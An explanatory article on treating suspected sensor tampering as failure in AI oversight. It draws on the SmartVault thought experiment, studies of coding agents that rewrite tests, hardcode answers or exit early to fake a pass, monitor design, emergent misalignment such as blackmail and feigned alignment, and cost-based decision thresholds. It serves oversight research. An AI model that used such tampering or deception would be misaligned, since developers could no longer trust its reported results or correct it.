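# Treating suspected sensor tampering as failure in AI oversight, and what the rule costs

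## Sensors, tampering and the rule for doubtful outcomes

In AI oversight, the conservative rule is a policy for deciding whether to accept what an AI system has done. It counts any outcome that might involve tampering as a failure, even if nobody can prove that tampering took place. A sensor is any source of evidence about an outcome, such as a camera, a log, a test suite or a report from a person. Tampering means making the sensors show a good outcome without bringing that outcome about. When developers build and test AI systems, they judge them largely by measurements that the systems themselves can affect, and the rule is a response to this weakness.

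### Measured outcomes and intended outcomes

Much of the training of current AI systems is reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task many times, a procedure scores each attempt (the score is called the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit them and run commands, are trained this way on a large scale. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual set-up. A developer resets a public software project to its state before a known bug was fixed and gives the agent a description of the bug. After the agent has finished, the developer runs hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. If the tests pass, the agent gets the reward. The method scales because no person has to look at the work.

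Measured outcomes can also guide a system without further training. A planning system generates many courses of action, predicts the result of each, and carries out the one whose predicted result scores best.

The developer wants a correct repair but measures whether the tests pass, which is an imperfect substitute. Gui points out that training reinforces whatever passes the tests, whether or not it is a real solution. An agent can delete a failing test, write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or make the program exit early with a signal of success. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the problem as models converging on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward".

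Tampering is one kind of reward hacking. An agent tampers if it rewrites a test so that broken code passes. An agent that finds a leaked copy of the official fix and pastes it in has also hacked the reward, but it hasn't tampered, because the bug is gone and the test results are accurate.

There is fairly direct evidence that this sort of training makes the problem worse. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In eight test settings, including customer service, sales records and programming, the later model in every pair exploited flaws in its task more often. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170% and was much larger in the programming settings than elsewhere.

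### The SmartVault

The standard illustration of sensor tampering is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In it, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond from thieves. Its many sensors and moving parts can work together in ways too complicated for the owner to manage, so the owner has an AI operate them.

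That AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the building carries out that sequence. People look at predicted footage and judge whether the result is good. Another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure looks for action sequences that this model rates highly. Some sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but people can judge the others only from the footage.

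Footage of a diamond sitting safely on its pedestal may come from a sequence of actions that stopped the thief, replaced the diamond with a fake, or interfered with the camera. The human judges give the same verdict in each case, so the search doesn't favor the honest sequence. Tampering doesn't require an AI that bears its owner ill will, because the search selects for what the camera will show. If fooling the camera is easier than stopping a capable thief, a thorough search will tend to find ways to fool the camera.

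Christiano and colleagues wanted to solve this by using what the predictor already represents. To predict footage from a doctored camera correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the doctoring, so perhaps developers can train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" truthfully. But people can supply training answers only for cases they understand. In those cases, a model that reports the truth and a model that reports what a human viewer would believe give identical answers, and training may produce either one. The conservative rule uses the record of actions and sensor readings that the overseers already have, without trying to read the predictor's knowledge.

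### A present-day case: agents that edit their own tests

Coding agents offer a real but much simpler version of the SmartVault. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight leading models nine programming problems with faulty automatic checkers. Several checkers accepted only one answer to a problem that allowed many. The agent could edit everything in its working folder: the problem, an empty solution file, the visible test cases and the script that ran them. Each model tried each problem five times, for 360 runs in the basic version of the experiment.

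The agent hacked the reward in 85 of those runs (23.6%). In 50 of them it wrote expected answers directly into its code, and in the other 35 it changed the test script or the test cases. It almost never hacked the reward on a control set of problems with sound checkers.

Gomez ran three further versions of the experiment, in which the agents had a written policy against reward hacking, a channel for reporting faults, or both. Across all four versions, agents edited the test files in 95 runs, and Gomez checked the solutions independently of the faulty checkers. The submitted solution was correct in 70 runs. In 10 it was wrong and the altered test passed it. In the other 15, the solution was either wrong and not recorded as passing, or its correctness could not be settled. Gomez counted all 95 as reward hacking, because the study's definition depended on the edit, not on whether the solution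 was correct. The agent mentioned the edit in its submitted answer in only three of these runs. The proportions may not carry over to other models, since two models from Google's Gemini family made 85 of the 95 edits and one of them produced all ten false passes.

An altered test file is weak evidence of tampering, because honest programming routinely involves changing tests. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents repairing slow software, 37% of 1,259 repairs changed at least one test file. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which followed four coding agents through tasks that asked for new tests, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps. None of those edits told the test runner to skip a test, and an agent's version of the tests never passed when the original tests failed. A judge therefore has to know what an edit did to the test, and sometimes cannot determine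 that from the record.

### How common reward hacking is

Recent measurements of how often AI agents cheat differ widely. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task. In one, the agent must work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, while a file with the coordinates is accessible to it. Overall cheating rates for nine agents ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker on 1 December 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises its figures. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward 0.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

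The same Claude model thus scores 11.2% on one test and 4.1% on the other, so a model's rate means little without the name of the test. Most of what CheatBench counts is looking at forbidden reference material, which is reward hacking but need not be tampering. A low score, as Phan and colleagues note, shows only that the agent passed up the opportunities the testers had planted. Still, the measurements all show that the behaviour persists in current models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempts by every model it examined in its cybersecurity tests, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* presents the rates as lower bounds because the detector may have missed cases.

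### Hardening the sensors

The obvious first defence is to make the sensors harder to fool. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* outlines a possible approach: deploy many redundant sensors, study how each can fail, have friendly teams attack them, and use other AI systems to help design sensors and find their weak points. In the SmartVault this could mean many cameras watching one another. For software, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) used three separate checks in *EvilGenie*, the benchmark from which Gomez drew the faulty problems: tests hidden from the agent, an AI judge that reads the code, and a detector for edits to the test files. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a system in which coding agents search benchmarks for exploitable flaws so that designers can fix them.

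Hardening makes tampering more difficult but doesn't stop models from attempting it. Gui cut the agents off from the internet, removed later fixes from the project's history and made the files read-only. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. Christiano and colleagues worried that extra cameras may stop working against a sufficiently sophisticated plan. They also disliked that the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

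### Where the conservative rule enters

No matter how good the sensors are, some outcomes will look successful but leave room for doubt. An adjudicator, which may be a person, an AI system or a fixed procedure, applies the conservative rule to these outcomes after the sensor readings are in and before anyone accepts the result. If the sensors show a failure, the outcome fails regardless of the rule. If they show success and the evidence excludes tampering to the adjudicator's satisfaction, the outcome stands. If they show success but the evidence neither shows nor excludes tampering, the outcome is ambiguous. The conservative rule counts an ambiguous outcome as a failure, whereas a lenient adjudicator would accept it because tampering had not been proved.

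Suppose the SmartVault's camera shows the diamond in place, but the picture froze for two seconds while the building carried out its plan. In the Alignment Research Center's formulation, the adjudicator can apply "a very conservative standard" in deciding whether the record is "potentially the result of sensor tampering", and does not have to work out what happened in those two seconds.

There are usually too many runs to examine individually, so developers use a monitor, an automated detector that flags runs that may involve reward hacking. AISI's monitor is a language model that reads the full sequence of another model's reasoning and actions. The institute revised it several times to reduce false flags, then estimated how many cases it missed by checking it against cases people had identified by hand. An adjudicator may review a flagged run, or the developer may treat the flag itself as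 the verdict.

Every outcome that looks successful is either honest or tampered, whatever the evidence shows, and the adjudicator either accepts it or does not, so there are four possible cases.

| | Accepted | Counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest outcome** | Correct acceptance | False positive |
| **Tampered outcome** | Missed tampering | Caught tampering |

The conservative rule moves every ambiguous outcome into the right-hand column, so missed tampering becomes caught tampering and some correct acceptances become false positives. Gomez's 70 correct solutions are a small-scale example. They were honest outcomes by the definition of tampering, since the agent did solve the problem, but a rule that fails every run with an edited test file would reject them along with the ten false passes. Even so, a developer might have good reason to discourage agents from rewriting their own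 tests without disclosing it.

Two rates describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of tampered outcomes it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest outcomes it flags. The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. In Gomez's experiment, 70 of the 95 runs with edited tests had correct solutions, but that fraction is not the false-positive rate, which would divide the wrongly flagged runs by all the honest runs, including the many in which the agent never touched a test.

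The effect of a failing verdict depends on its use. A planning system drops the plan and looks for another. In training, a developer can apply a penalty, which lowers the flagged run's reward to discourage whatever the system did. Screening is a milder option, in which the developer leaves the run out of training so that it has no effect on the system. In a test of what a model can do, the suspect run counts as an unsuccessful attempt. Counting it this way can matter a great deal, as it did when cheating disrupted an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the testing organisation METR.

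The rule has four main drawbacks. It penalises honest work that looks suspicious. It rejects useful new actions, because an adjudicator will find it hard to rule out tampering in an action they have never seen before. It favours plans that are easy to check over plans that achieve more, since a system gains nothing from a success it cannot demonstrate. It also requires the developer to give up performance, money or time to use the safer method. This loss of competitiveness, often called the alignment tax, creates commercial pressure to relax the standard when rivals do not apply it.

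## Why doubt is counted as failure

The main argument for accepting these costs comes from Paul Christiano, who wrote the Alignment Research Center's December 2022 post on distinguishing mechanisms. The centre hoped to catch tampering by looking inside the predictor. A predictor might forecast a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there or because somebody will doctor the feed, and its internal workings should differ between the two cases. If developers could always detect that difference, they wouldn't have to judge by the footage. Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some precise version of this claim is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The conservative rule comes from his discussion of what to do if the claim is false.

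### An easier question than detection

If nobody can tell from the predictor whether a plan involves tampering, overseers have to work from the record alone. Under the conservative standard, they only have to decide whether the record could be the result of tampering. That is an easier question than whether a machine rebellion has happened, and Christiano pointed out that they don't need a sensor that reliably detects one.

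A reliable detector has to both clear honest outcomes and catch tampered ones. Under the conservative rule, an adjudicator has to be right only about the outcomes they accept, because anything they can't settle counts as a failure. When the vault camera froze for two seconds, the adjudicator only had to notice that the gap was long enough for somebody to swap the diamond. Similarly, auditors can refuse to approve accounts with missing receipts even if they don't know whether anyone stole the money.

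Some warning signs are also easier to spot than the tampering itself. In many of the most worrying plans in the Alignment Research Center post, the AI creates another agent that interferes with the sensors. Overseers may not know how the second agent would do this, but they can watch the first AI's actions closely for signs that it is creating one.

An adjudicator who rejected every plan would never miss tampering but would be useless. The easier question therefore helps only if some worthwhile plans leave a record clean enough to pass.

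### Why a good plan should not be borderline

In an appendix to the 2021 report that introduced the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues argue that good plans will pass. They describe "narrow" elicitation, which means getting truthful answers only to questions that already make sense to the person asking and that have a clear answer for anyone who understands what is going on. This excludes borderline cases and unfamiliar concepts.

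They thought there was a good chance that this would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. An AI system could protect people much as the vault protects the diamond, giving them time to grow wiser and work out what they want. If such a plan goes well, people are plainly alive and healthy. Once that becomes unclear, the appendix argues, "something has already gone wrong". An adjudicator could therefore fail every unclear case without rejecting a good future.

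The appendix also explains that when footage appears to show healthy people, overseers need to know whether the ordinary explanation is true, which is that the people are healthy and a working camera recorded them. The footage could also show actors, lifelike machines or a moving picture held in front of the lens, but then it looks normal only because somebody worked to make it look that way. If the ordinary explanation is false, overseers don't need to know which of the others is true.

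Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that makes a strawberry from scratch. People could argue endlessly about whether the object is really a strawberry, but it clearly didn't grow on a strawberry plant. An adjudicator can likewise fail an outcome because of its strange history without settling the harder question.

Applying this argument to the conservative rule requires another assumption. Most of the unclear cases in the appendix are conceptual, such as whether some altered being still counts as a healthy human. The adjudicator's doubt is about evidence, and a person can be well while the camera pointed at them is broken. For the rule to reject few safe outcomes, people who are safe must also be able to show it easily. That is plausible for human safety, since safe people can talk to one another, receive visitors and appear on many independent sensors.

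The argument has gaps even for human safety. Christiano and colleagues assume that it is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while an AI pursues complex plans. They also accept that narrow questions won't reveal subtle manipulation. For example, someone who watches a ten-second advertisement expertly designed to change their values years later will pass every check on their health and safety.

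The argument fits ordinary technical work much less well. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn that a program can pass the tests its author could see and fail the hidden ones without being a case of reward hacking, because ordinary bugs and incomplete solutions produce the same pattern. They used an AI monitor to separate reward hacking from these ordinary errors. Its agreement with human labels ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so there was a fair amount of disagreement even about short programs.

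Honest programmers also change test files all the time, as the repairs to slow software showed. Uncertainty about a bug fix is routine, whereas being unable to tell whether a patient is alive is bad news in itself. In technical work, the case for the rule therefore has to rest on how much harm each of the two possible errors would do.

### The unequal cost of the two errors

If an adjudicator rejects an honest plan, the planner uses the next best one, and the loss is the difference in value between the two. Accepting a tampered plan means the diamond is gone, and the owner has no reason to act because the camera still shows it. The ratio of these losses determines how likely tampering has to be before rejection is the better choice.

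Accepting a plan that tampers with the sensors may be impossible to correct when the system is very capable. The Alignment Research Center post describes developers who keep improving their sensors and get systems that work well for a long time, until one of them suddenly and catastrophically takes control from humanity. This is a forecast, and nobody has observed anything like it. But if it is even moderately likely, rejecting many plans would be a small loss by comparison.

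Wrong acceptances also become more common when a system searches for outcomes that pass. Christiano illustrated this with the Fermat test, a quick check for whether a number *n* is prime. The tester picks a random whole number *a* smaller than *n* and passes *n* if

*a*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *n*),

which means that *a*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. Almost every other number fails for some choice of *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for all of them. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

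Someone who tests random numbers for primality will hardly ever meet a Carmichael number, which passes the test without being prime. But if they search for a number that passes the test and also has a property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, they may find a Carmichael number, even though the test is almost perfect on random numbers. A planner searching for feasible actions that produce good footage is in the same position. An adjudicator's accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy on the plans that the search finds.

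A small number of wrong acceptances during training can change what a model learns. Khalifa and colleagues built a task in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the problem file and the test file, while the researchers check separately whether it solved the original problem. They collected about 16,000 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate the examples, then trained them further with reinforcement learning, using the test result as the main reward.

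Two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, ended up cheating in more than 96% of cases, though neither had learned to cheat when it went straight to reinforcement learning. The Qwen2.5 model nearly always tampered with the test, rewriting it so that it reported success. When the researchers removed the cheated examples beforehand and repeated the training with that model, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, its best result in any condition they tried.

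The effect varied between models, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated after seeing the same examples. The experiment also shows the harm of missed tampering more clearly than the benefit of the conservative rule. The researchers could check every answer exactly, so they removed only the cheated examples, whereas an adjudicator acting on suspicion would have thrown out some honest ones too.

### Wider damage from missed tampering

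Missed tampering in training may also do harm far outside the original task. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that could be passed by cheating, taken from the company's real training environments. They told the models about the cheats either with hints in the prompt or by first training them on synthetic documents that described the cheats.

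In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the experiment with openly available models and the same three cheats, all of which are forms of tampering. A model could end the program with a success signal before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or alter the test framework so that it reported a pass.

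The Anthropic researchers then gave the models six tests of behaviour unrelated to the coding tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov, summarising the results in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, write that the models that had learned to cheat showed strong and consistent misalignment on all six. They pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged work. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. If this happens reliably, accepting a faked test result does much more harm than letting through one broken program.

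Three measures reduced the harm: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training based on human feedback, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable, which is known as inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, describe inoculation prompting as the most reliable of the measures the Anthropic team tested, and they found the same effect in their own experiment. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, five times under each condition, then combined ten metrics of misalignment into one score. One metric came from a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and another came from a scenario in which it could frame a colleague.

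Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, and those runs ended with misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. It didn't rise in runs where the models never learned to cheat. When the prompt described reward hacking as aligned behaviour, the models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that hadn't.

The models trained with the reassuring prompt tampered and were rewarded for it, but the wider harm mostly didn't appear. This weakens the claim that every missed case is harmful. The damage seems to come partly from how the model interprets cheating, which a developer can influence with a sentence in the prompt. Even with inoculation, though, the results are still faked, and the developer still ends up with a model that cheats on its training tasks.

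Reframing is also less dependable than this result suggests. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of an inoculation prompt on one small model and saw no clear benefit. On two of their tests, the highest misalignment came from runs that used inoculation prompts.

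Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that reframing can hide the problem. After inoculation, their models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training prompt, even if its meaning was harmless or opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the models learned from their own outputs, as in reinforcement learning.

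Diluting the bad examples with good ones had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when it was told to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples. The models in these experiments were trained only to imitate examples, so the figures may not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. They do suggest that developers shouldn't assume a few bad examples are harmless just because the finished model passes the usual tests.

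Other researchers have found little or no wider harm. Golechha and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat consistently, but the models' overall misalignment rates were mostly low. They were 4.0% to 6.4% in the worst runs with hints in the prompt, and 5.7% to 12.8% in the runs that learned to cheat after training on documents. Much of the increase came from a single test, in which one model framed a colleague 65% of the time.

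Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of coding tasks that could be cheated on, without documents describing the cheats. Both models came to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Both scored close to zero on the six tests from the Anthropic study, except for one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training. The researchers tried to make the damage worse by telling the model during training that reward hacking was a sign of a broken, misaligned system, but this made almost no difference.

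Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition to misbehave. They also think the missing documents may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's result, because documents about reward hacking could teach a model to treat it as a single trait of a malicious character.

There is good evidence that missed tampering leads to more tampering, but the evidence that it leads to general misalignment is mixed. Most of these experiments also studied models that cheated in a large share of their attempts by the end of training, so they provide little evidence about the harm from one extra missed case. The argument from unequal stakes is therefore strongest for irreversible plans by capable systems. For a routine training run, the harm from a miss depends on the model, the tasks and the prompt, and a developer may not know it in advance.

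### The opposite rule for training answers

The 2021 report resolves doubt the other way when the aim is to train a model to answer questions truthfully. Christiano and colleagues propose comparing each answer *A* with an alternative answer *A′* and scoring it as follows:

- loss = 1 if *A* is unambiguously worse than *A′*
- loss = 0 otherwise

The loss measures how strongly training discourages an answer. A doubtful answer gets no loss, so the model is penalized only when the human judge is confident that the answer was wrong.

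Doubt is counted as failure because two models can give identical answers in training even though one reports the truth and the other reports what a human viewer would believe. Suppose someone swaps the diamond while the camera is frozen. The truthful model answers that the diamond is gone, and a judge who trusts the footage marks this as an error. The other model answers that the diamond is safe and gets full marks. Every confident human mistake favours the model that copies human beliefs, and with enough of them, training will produce that model.

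If training takes 10,000 examples, Christiano and colleagues are comfortable only if the rate of such mistakes is well below one in 10,000. They suggest training an AI critic to point out how the judge might be wrong. The critic would often leave the judge undecided, which is acceptable as long as enough confident verdicts remain to train on.

The lenient rule accepts some bad answers. Suppose the diamond stayed in the room and the model had given that only a 10% chance. The answer looks poor, but a single case doesn't prove that 90% would have been better. The report treats this as a technical difficulty that a more careful training set-up could overcome.

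The same two seconds of frozen footage should thus be enough to reject a plan but not to penalise an answer. Each rule avoids the worse mistake. A planner that wrongly rejects an honest plan can choose another and is no more dishonest than before, but a model that loses marks for a true answer learns to give a different one next time. A developer therefore can't simply apply the conservative rule for choosing plans to training, where the system also learns from each verdict. Screening out a doubtful run is closer to the lenient rule for answers, whereas penalising it treats the doubt as proof.

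### Tampering that raises no suspicion

The conservative rule counts an outcome as failure only when tampering is suspected, so a tampered outcome with a clean record will pass. The Alignment Research Center post offers some reassurance by noting that it is hard to imagine a human rebellion succeeding in the modern world without leaving a trace. But a system much more capable than people might manage it. The rule also filters out clumsy attempts, so any tampering that gets through will tend to look normal.

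Much then depends on how the planner generates its actions. Christiano thought it far easier to build sensors that random actions can't fool than sensors that a powerful AI can't fool. With good enough sensors, convincing tampering would happen only if some part of the system was aiming for it. That part might have to represent the difference between tampering and honest work, and developers could then try to detect the difference there. He thought the main obstacle was that a system might be able to propose successful plans without representing the difference at all.

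Christiano had two larger worries about relying on hardened sensors and conservative judgement. One concerns what counts as a sensor reading. The owner of the vault thinks of a reading as what the camera sees, but the predictor learns from stored data and may treat a reading as whatever ends up in a file in a data centre. A system that seized control of the data centre could then fabricate any history of readings, including one that showed the adjudicator nothing wrong. More cameras wouldn't help, because their footage would end up in the same files. He expected even deeper ambiguities of this kind in practice, and preferred methods that don't depend on how a predictor resolves them.

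Christiano also worried about a world in which such a defence succeeds. The most capable AI systems would all in some sense "want" to tamper with their sensors, and only the defenders' greater physical power would stop them. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset that balance. He called this a vague unease and allowed that careful study of the actual risks might remove it. The conservative rule doesn't change this situation when overseers use it only to choose between plans, because the planner that proposed a rejected plan keeps searching in the same way.

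## Where to set the threshold

Anyone applying the conservative rule has to decide how much doubt is enough to fail an outcome. Decision theory can express that threshold as a probability, based on the unequal harms of the two errors. The round numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

### The break-even probability

Suppose an adjudicator has studied the record of an outcome and puts the probability of tampering at *p*. Let C_fp be the cost of a false positive and C_miss the cost of missed tampering. Failing the outcome is a mistake only if it was honest, so the expected cost of failing it is (1 − *p*) × C_fp. Accepting it is a mistake only if it was tampered, so the expected cost of accepting it is *p* × C_miss. Failing it is the cheaper choice when

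*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_fp,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss).

Elkan (2001) derived this threshold from a general table of costs in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives it in the same form as here. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false positive | Fail the outcome if the probability of tampering is above |
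|---|---|
| One nineteenth | 95% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |

The top row is roughly the standard of a criminal court. People sometimes put "proof beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95%, as Kaplow (2011) notes in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*. A court using this figure would treat a wrongful conviction as 19 times worse than a wrongful acquittal. The conservative rule belongs at the bottom of the table.

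High stakes alone don't justify a low threshold, since they can make both missed tampering and false alarms more harmful. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) illustrates this with surgery. Doctors weigh how much an operation helps people who need it against how much it harms people who don't. It would be absurd to settle every decision about surgery by asking whether the patient is more likely than not to have the disease, or by a slogan about how many sick people may go untreated to spare one healthy person.

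The right threshold can also differ from case to case. In an example from Elkan, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the whole amount, and a bank that approves a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. It will therefore refuse many large payments that are probably legitimate. By the same reasoning, an adjudicator should demand more certainty about an irreversible action than about a routine bug fix.

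Elkan also warns against measuring the two costs from different baselines, a mistake he found in a widely used dataset on bank loans. For a planning system, the natural baseline is the plan it would use instead. Suppose an honest plan is worth 100, the next best plan is worth 90, and a tampered plan does 900 worth of damage. Rejecting the honest plan loses 10. Accepting the tampered one loses 990, the damage plus the 90 the fallback would have earned. Accepting a tampered plan is then 99 times worse than rejecting an honest one, so the threshold is a 1% chance of tampering. If the only alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0, the losses become 100 and 900 and the threshold rises to 10%. A developer with good fallback plans can therefore reject plans on much weaker suspicion.

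The Alignment Research Center's phrase "potentially the result of sensor tampering" gives no numerical threshold. If "potentially" means any possibility at all, the threshold is zero and the adjudicator has to reject everything, because no camera footage or test log makes tampering strictly impossible. By the formula, a zero threshold makes sense only if rejecting honest outcomes does no harm or a miss is infinitely bad. The same post suggests a more workable reading when it describes searching the record for anything "avoidably funny". If an honest plan could easily have avoided an oddity, the planner can propose the plan again without it, so a false positive does little harm and a low threshold is reasonable.

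A threshold of 1% is also hard to apply accurately. Many monitors produce a score, but a score of 0.01 need not mean a 1% chance of tampering. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier usually gives probabilities that are too extreme, although it tends to rank cases in the right order. He recommends finding the cut-off by experiment. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* describes one way to do this, which is to try each possible cut-off on cases with known answers and keep the one with the lowest total misclassification cost. This takes a lot of checking when tampering is rare. Auditors would have to examine about 300 randomly chosen accepted outcomes, and find no tampering in any of them, before they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%.

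### Why most flags can be wrong

A monitor's flag is evidence of tampering, but the probability that a flagged run was tampered with also depends on how common tampering is. Suppose a developer has 10,000 runs, 2% of which were tampered with, and the monitor flags 95% of the tampered runs and 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tampered** | 190 | 10 | 200 |
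| **Honest** | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Of the 680 flagged runs, 490 (about 72%) are honest. This happens even with a fairly good monitor because there are 49 honest runs for every tampered one, so the 5% of honest runs it flags outnumber the 95% of tampered runs it catches. Of the 9,320 runs the monitor lets through, only 10 (about 0.1%) are tampered.

Whether the developer should fail the flagged runs depends on how much worse a miss is than a false positive. Each flagged run has about a 28% chance of being tampered. If a miss is 99 times worse, this is far above the 1% threshold for failing a run. Counting a false positive as one unit of harm, failing the flagged runs causes 490 units from the honest runs and 990 from the ten misses, for a total of 1,480. Accepting everything would cause 19,800 units, and rejecting everything would cause 9,800. If the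 two errors are equally bad, the developer would do better to ignore the monitor and accept everything, which causes only 200 units of harm, compared with 500 for failing the flagged runs.

The same monitor can also be too weak for the rule. If 2,000 of 10,000 runs are tampered, it misses 100 of them and clears 7,600 of the 8,000 honest runs. About 1.3% of the cleared runs are tampered, so under a 1% threshold the adjudicator would have to reject even the runs that raised no alarm. This happens once about 16% of runs are tampered. A developer in that position needs better sensors or a system that tampers less often, since being stricter about flags would not help.

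At the opposite extreme, all flags are false. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes one training run in which the model never hacked the reward, but the monitor initially flagged about 60% of its attempts.

Developers often set up a monitor using examples in which tampering is much more common than in real use. Elkan proved a formula for correcting the resulting probabilities. If half the examples were tampered and the monitor gives a run a 90% probability of tampering, the corrected probability is about 16% when 2% of real runs are tampered. The correction assumes that tampered and honest runs each look the way they did in the examples, which stops being true when a system finds a new way to tamper.

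### Several checks at once

If a single alarm is enough to fail a run, every redundant sensor gives an honest run another chance to fail. Suppose there are *k* checks, each with a false-positive rate of *a*, and their errors are independent. An honest run passes one check with probability 1 − *a* and passes all of them with probability (1 − *a*)ᵏ. The share of honest runs that set off at least one alarm is therefore

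1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ.

If each check has a 1% false-positive rate, ten independent checks together flag 9.6% of honest runs, and a hundred flag 63%. To keep the combined rate at 1% with ten checks, the developer would have to lower each check's rate to about 0.1%.

Alternatively, the developer can require two alarms. Ten independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, then fail only about 0.4% of honest runs. The loss of recall depends on how much tampering each check catches. If each one catches half of all tampering, independently of the others, requiring two alarms lowers recall from 99.9% to 98.9%. If each catches only a fifth, recall falls from 89% to 62%.

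A developer can use the break-even formula to choose which version to use. Suppose again that 2% of runs are tampered, and that ten independent checks each catch half of all tampering and wrongly flag 1% of honest runs. An alarm from one check is 50 times as likely on a tampered run as on an honest one. Silence from a check is about half as likely on a tampered run as on an honest one, so nine silences together more than offset one alarm. The probability of tampering after one alarm and nine silences is about 0.2%, which is low enough to accept the run even under a 1% threshold. After two alarms and eight silences it is about 18%, so the adjudicator should fail the run. With these checks, failing runs on a single alarm is stricter than a 1% threshold requires.

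This conclusion depends heavily on the errors being independent. False alarms often have a common cause, such as a power cut that interrupts several cameras at once. If all ten checks always gave a false alarm on the same honest runs, the combined false-positive rate would be 1% whether the developer required one alarm or two. Correlated false alarms therefore bring the false-positive rate below 9.6% for the single-alarm rule and above 0.4% for the two-alarm rule.

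Correlated misses matter more for safety. If the same trick gets past all ten checks, their combined recall is no better than one check's. In the example, the nine checks that raised no alarm would then be only as much evidence against tampering as one such check. The probability of tampering after one alarm would be about 34%, not 0.2%, so the adjudicator should fail that run.

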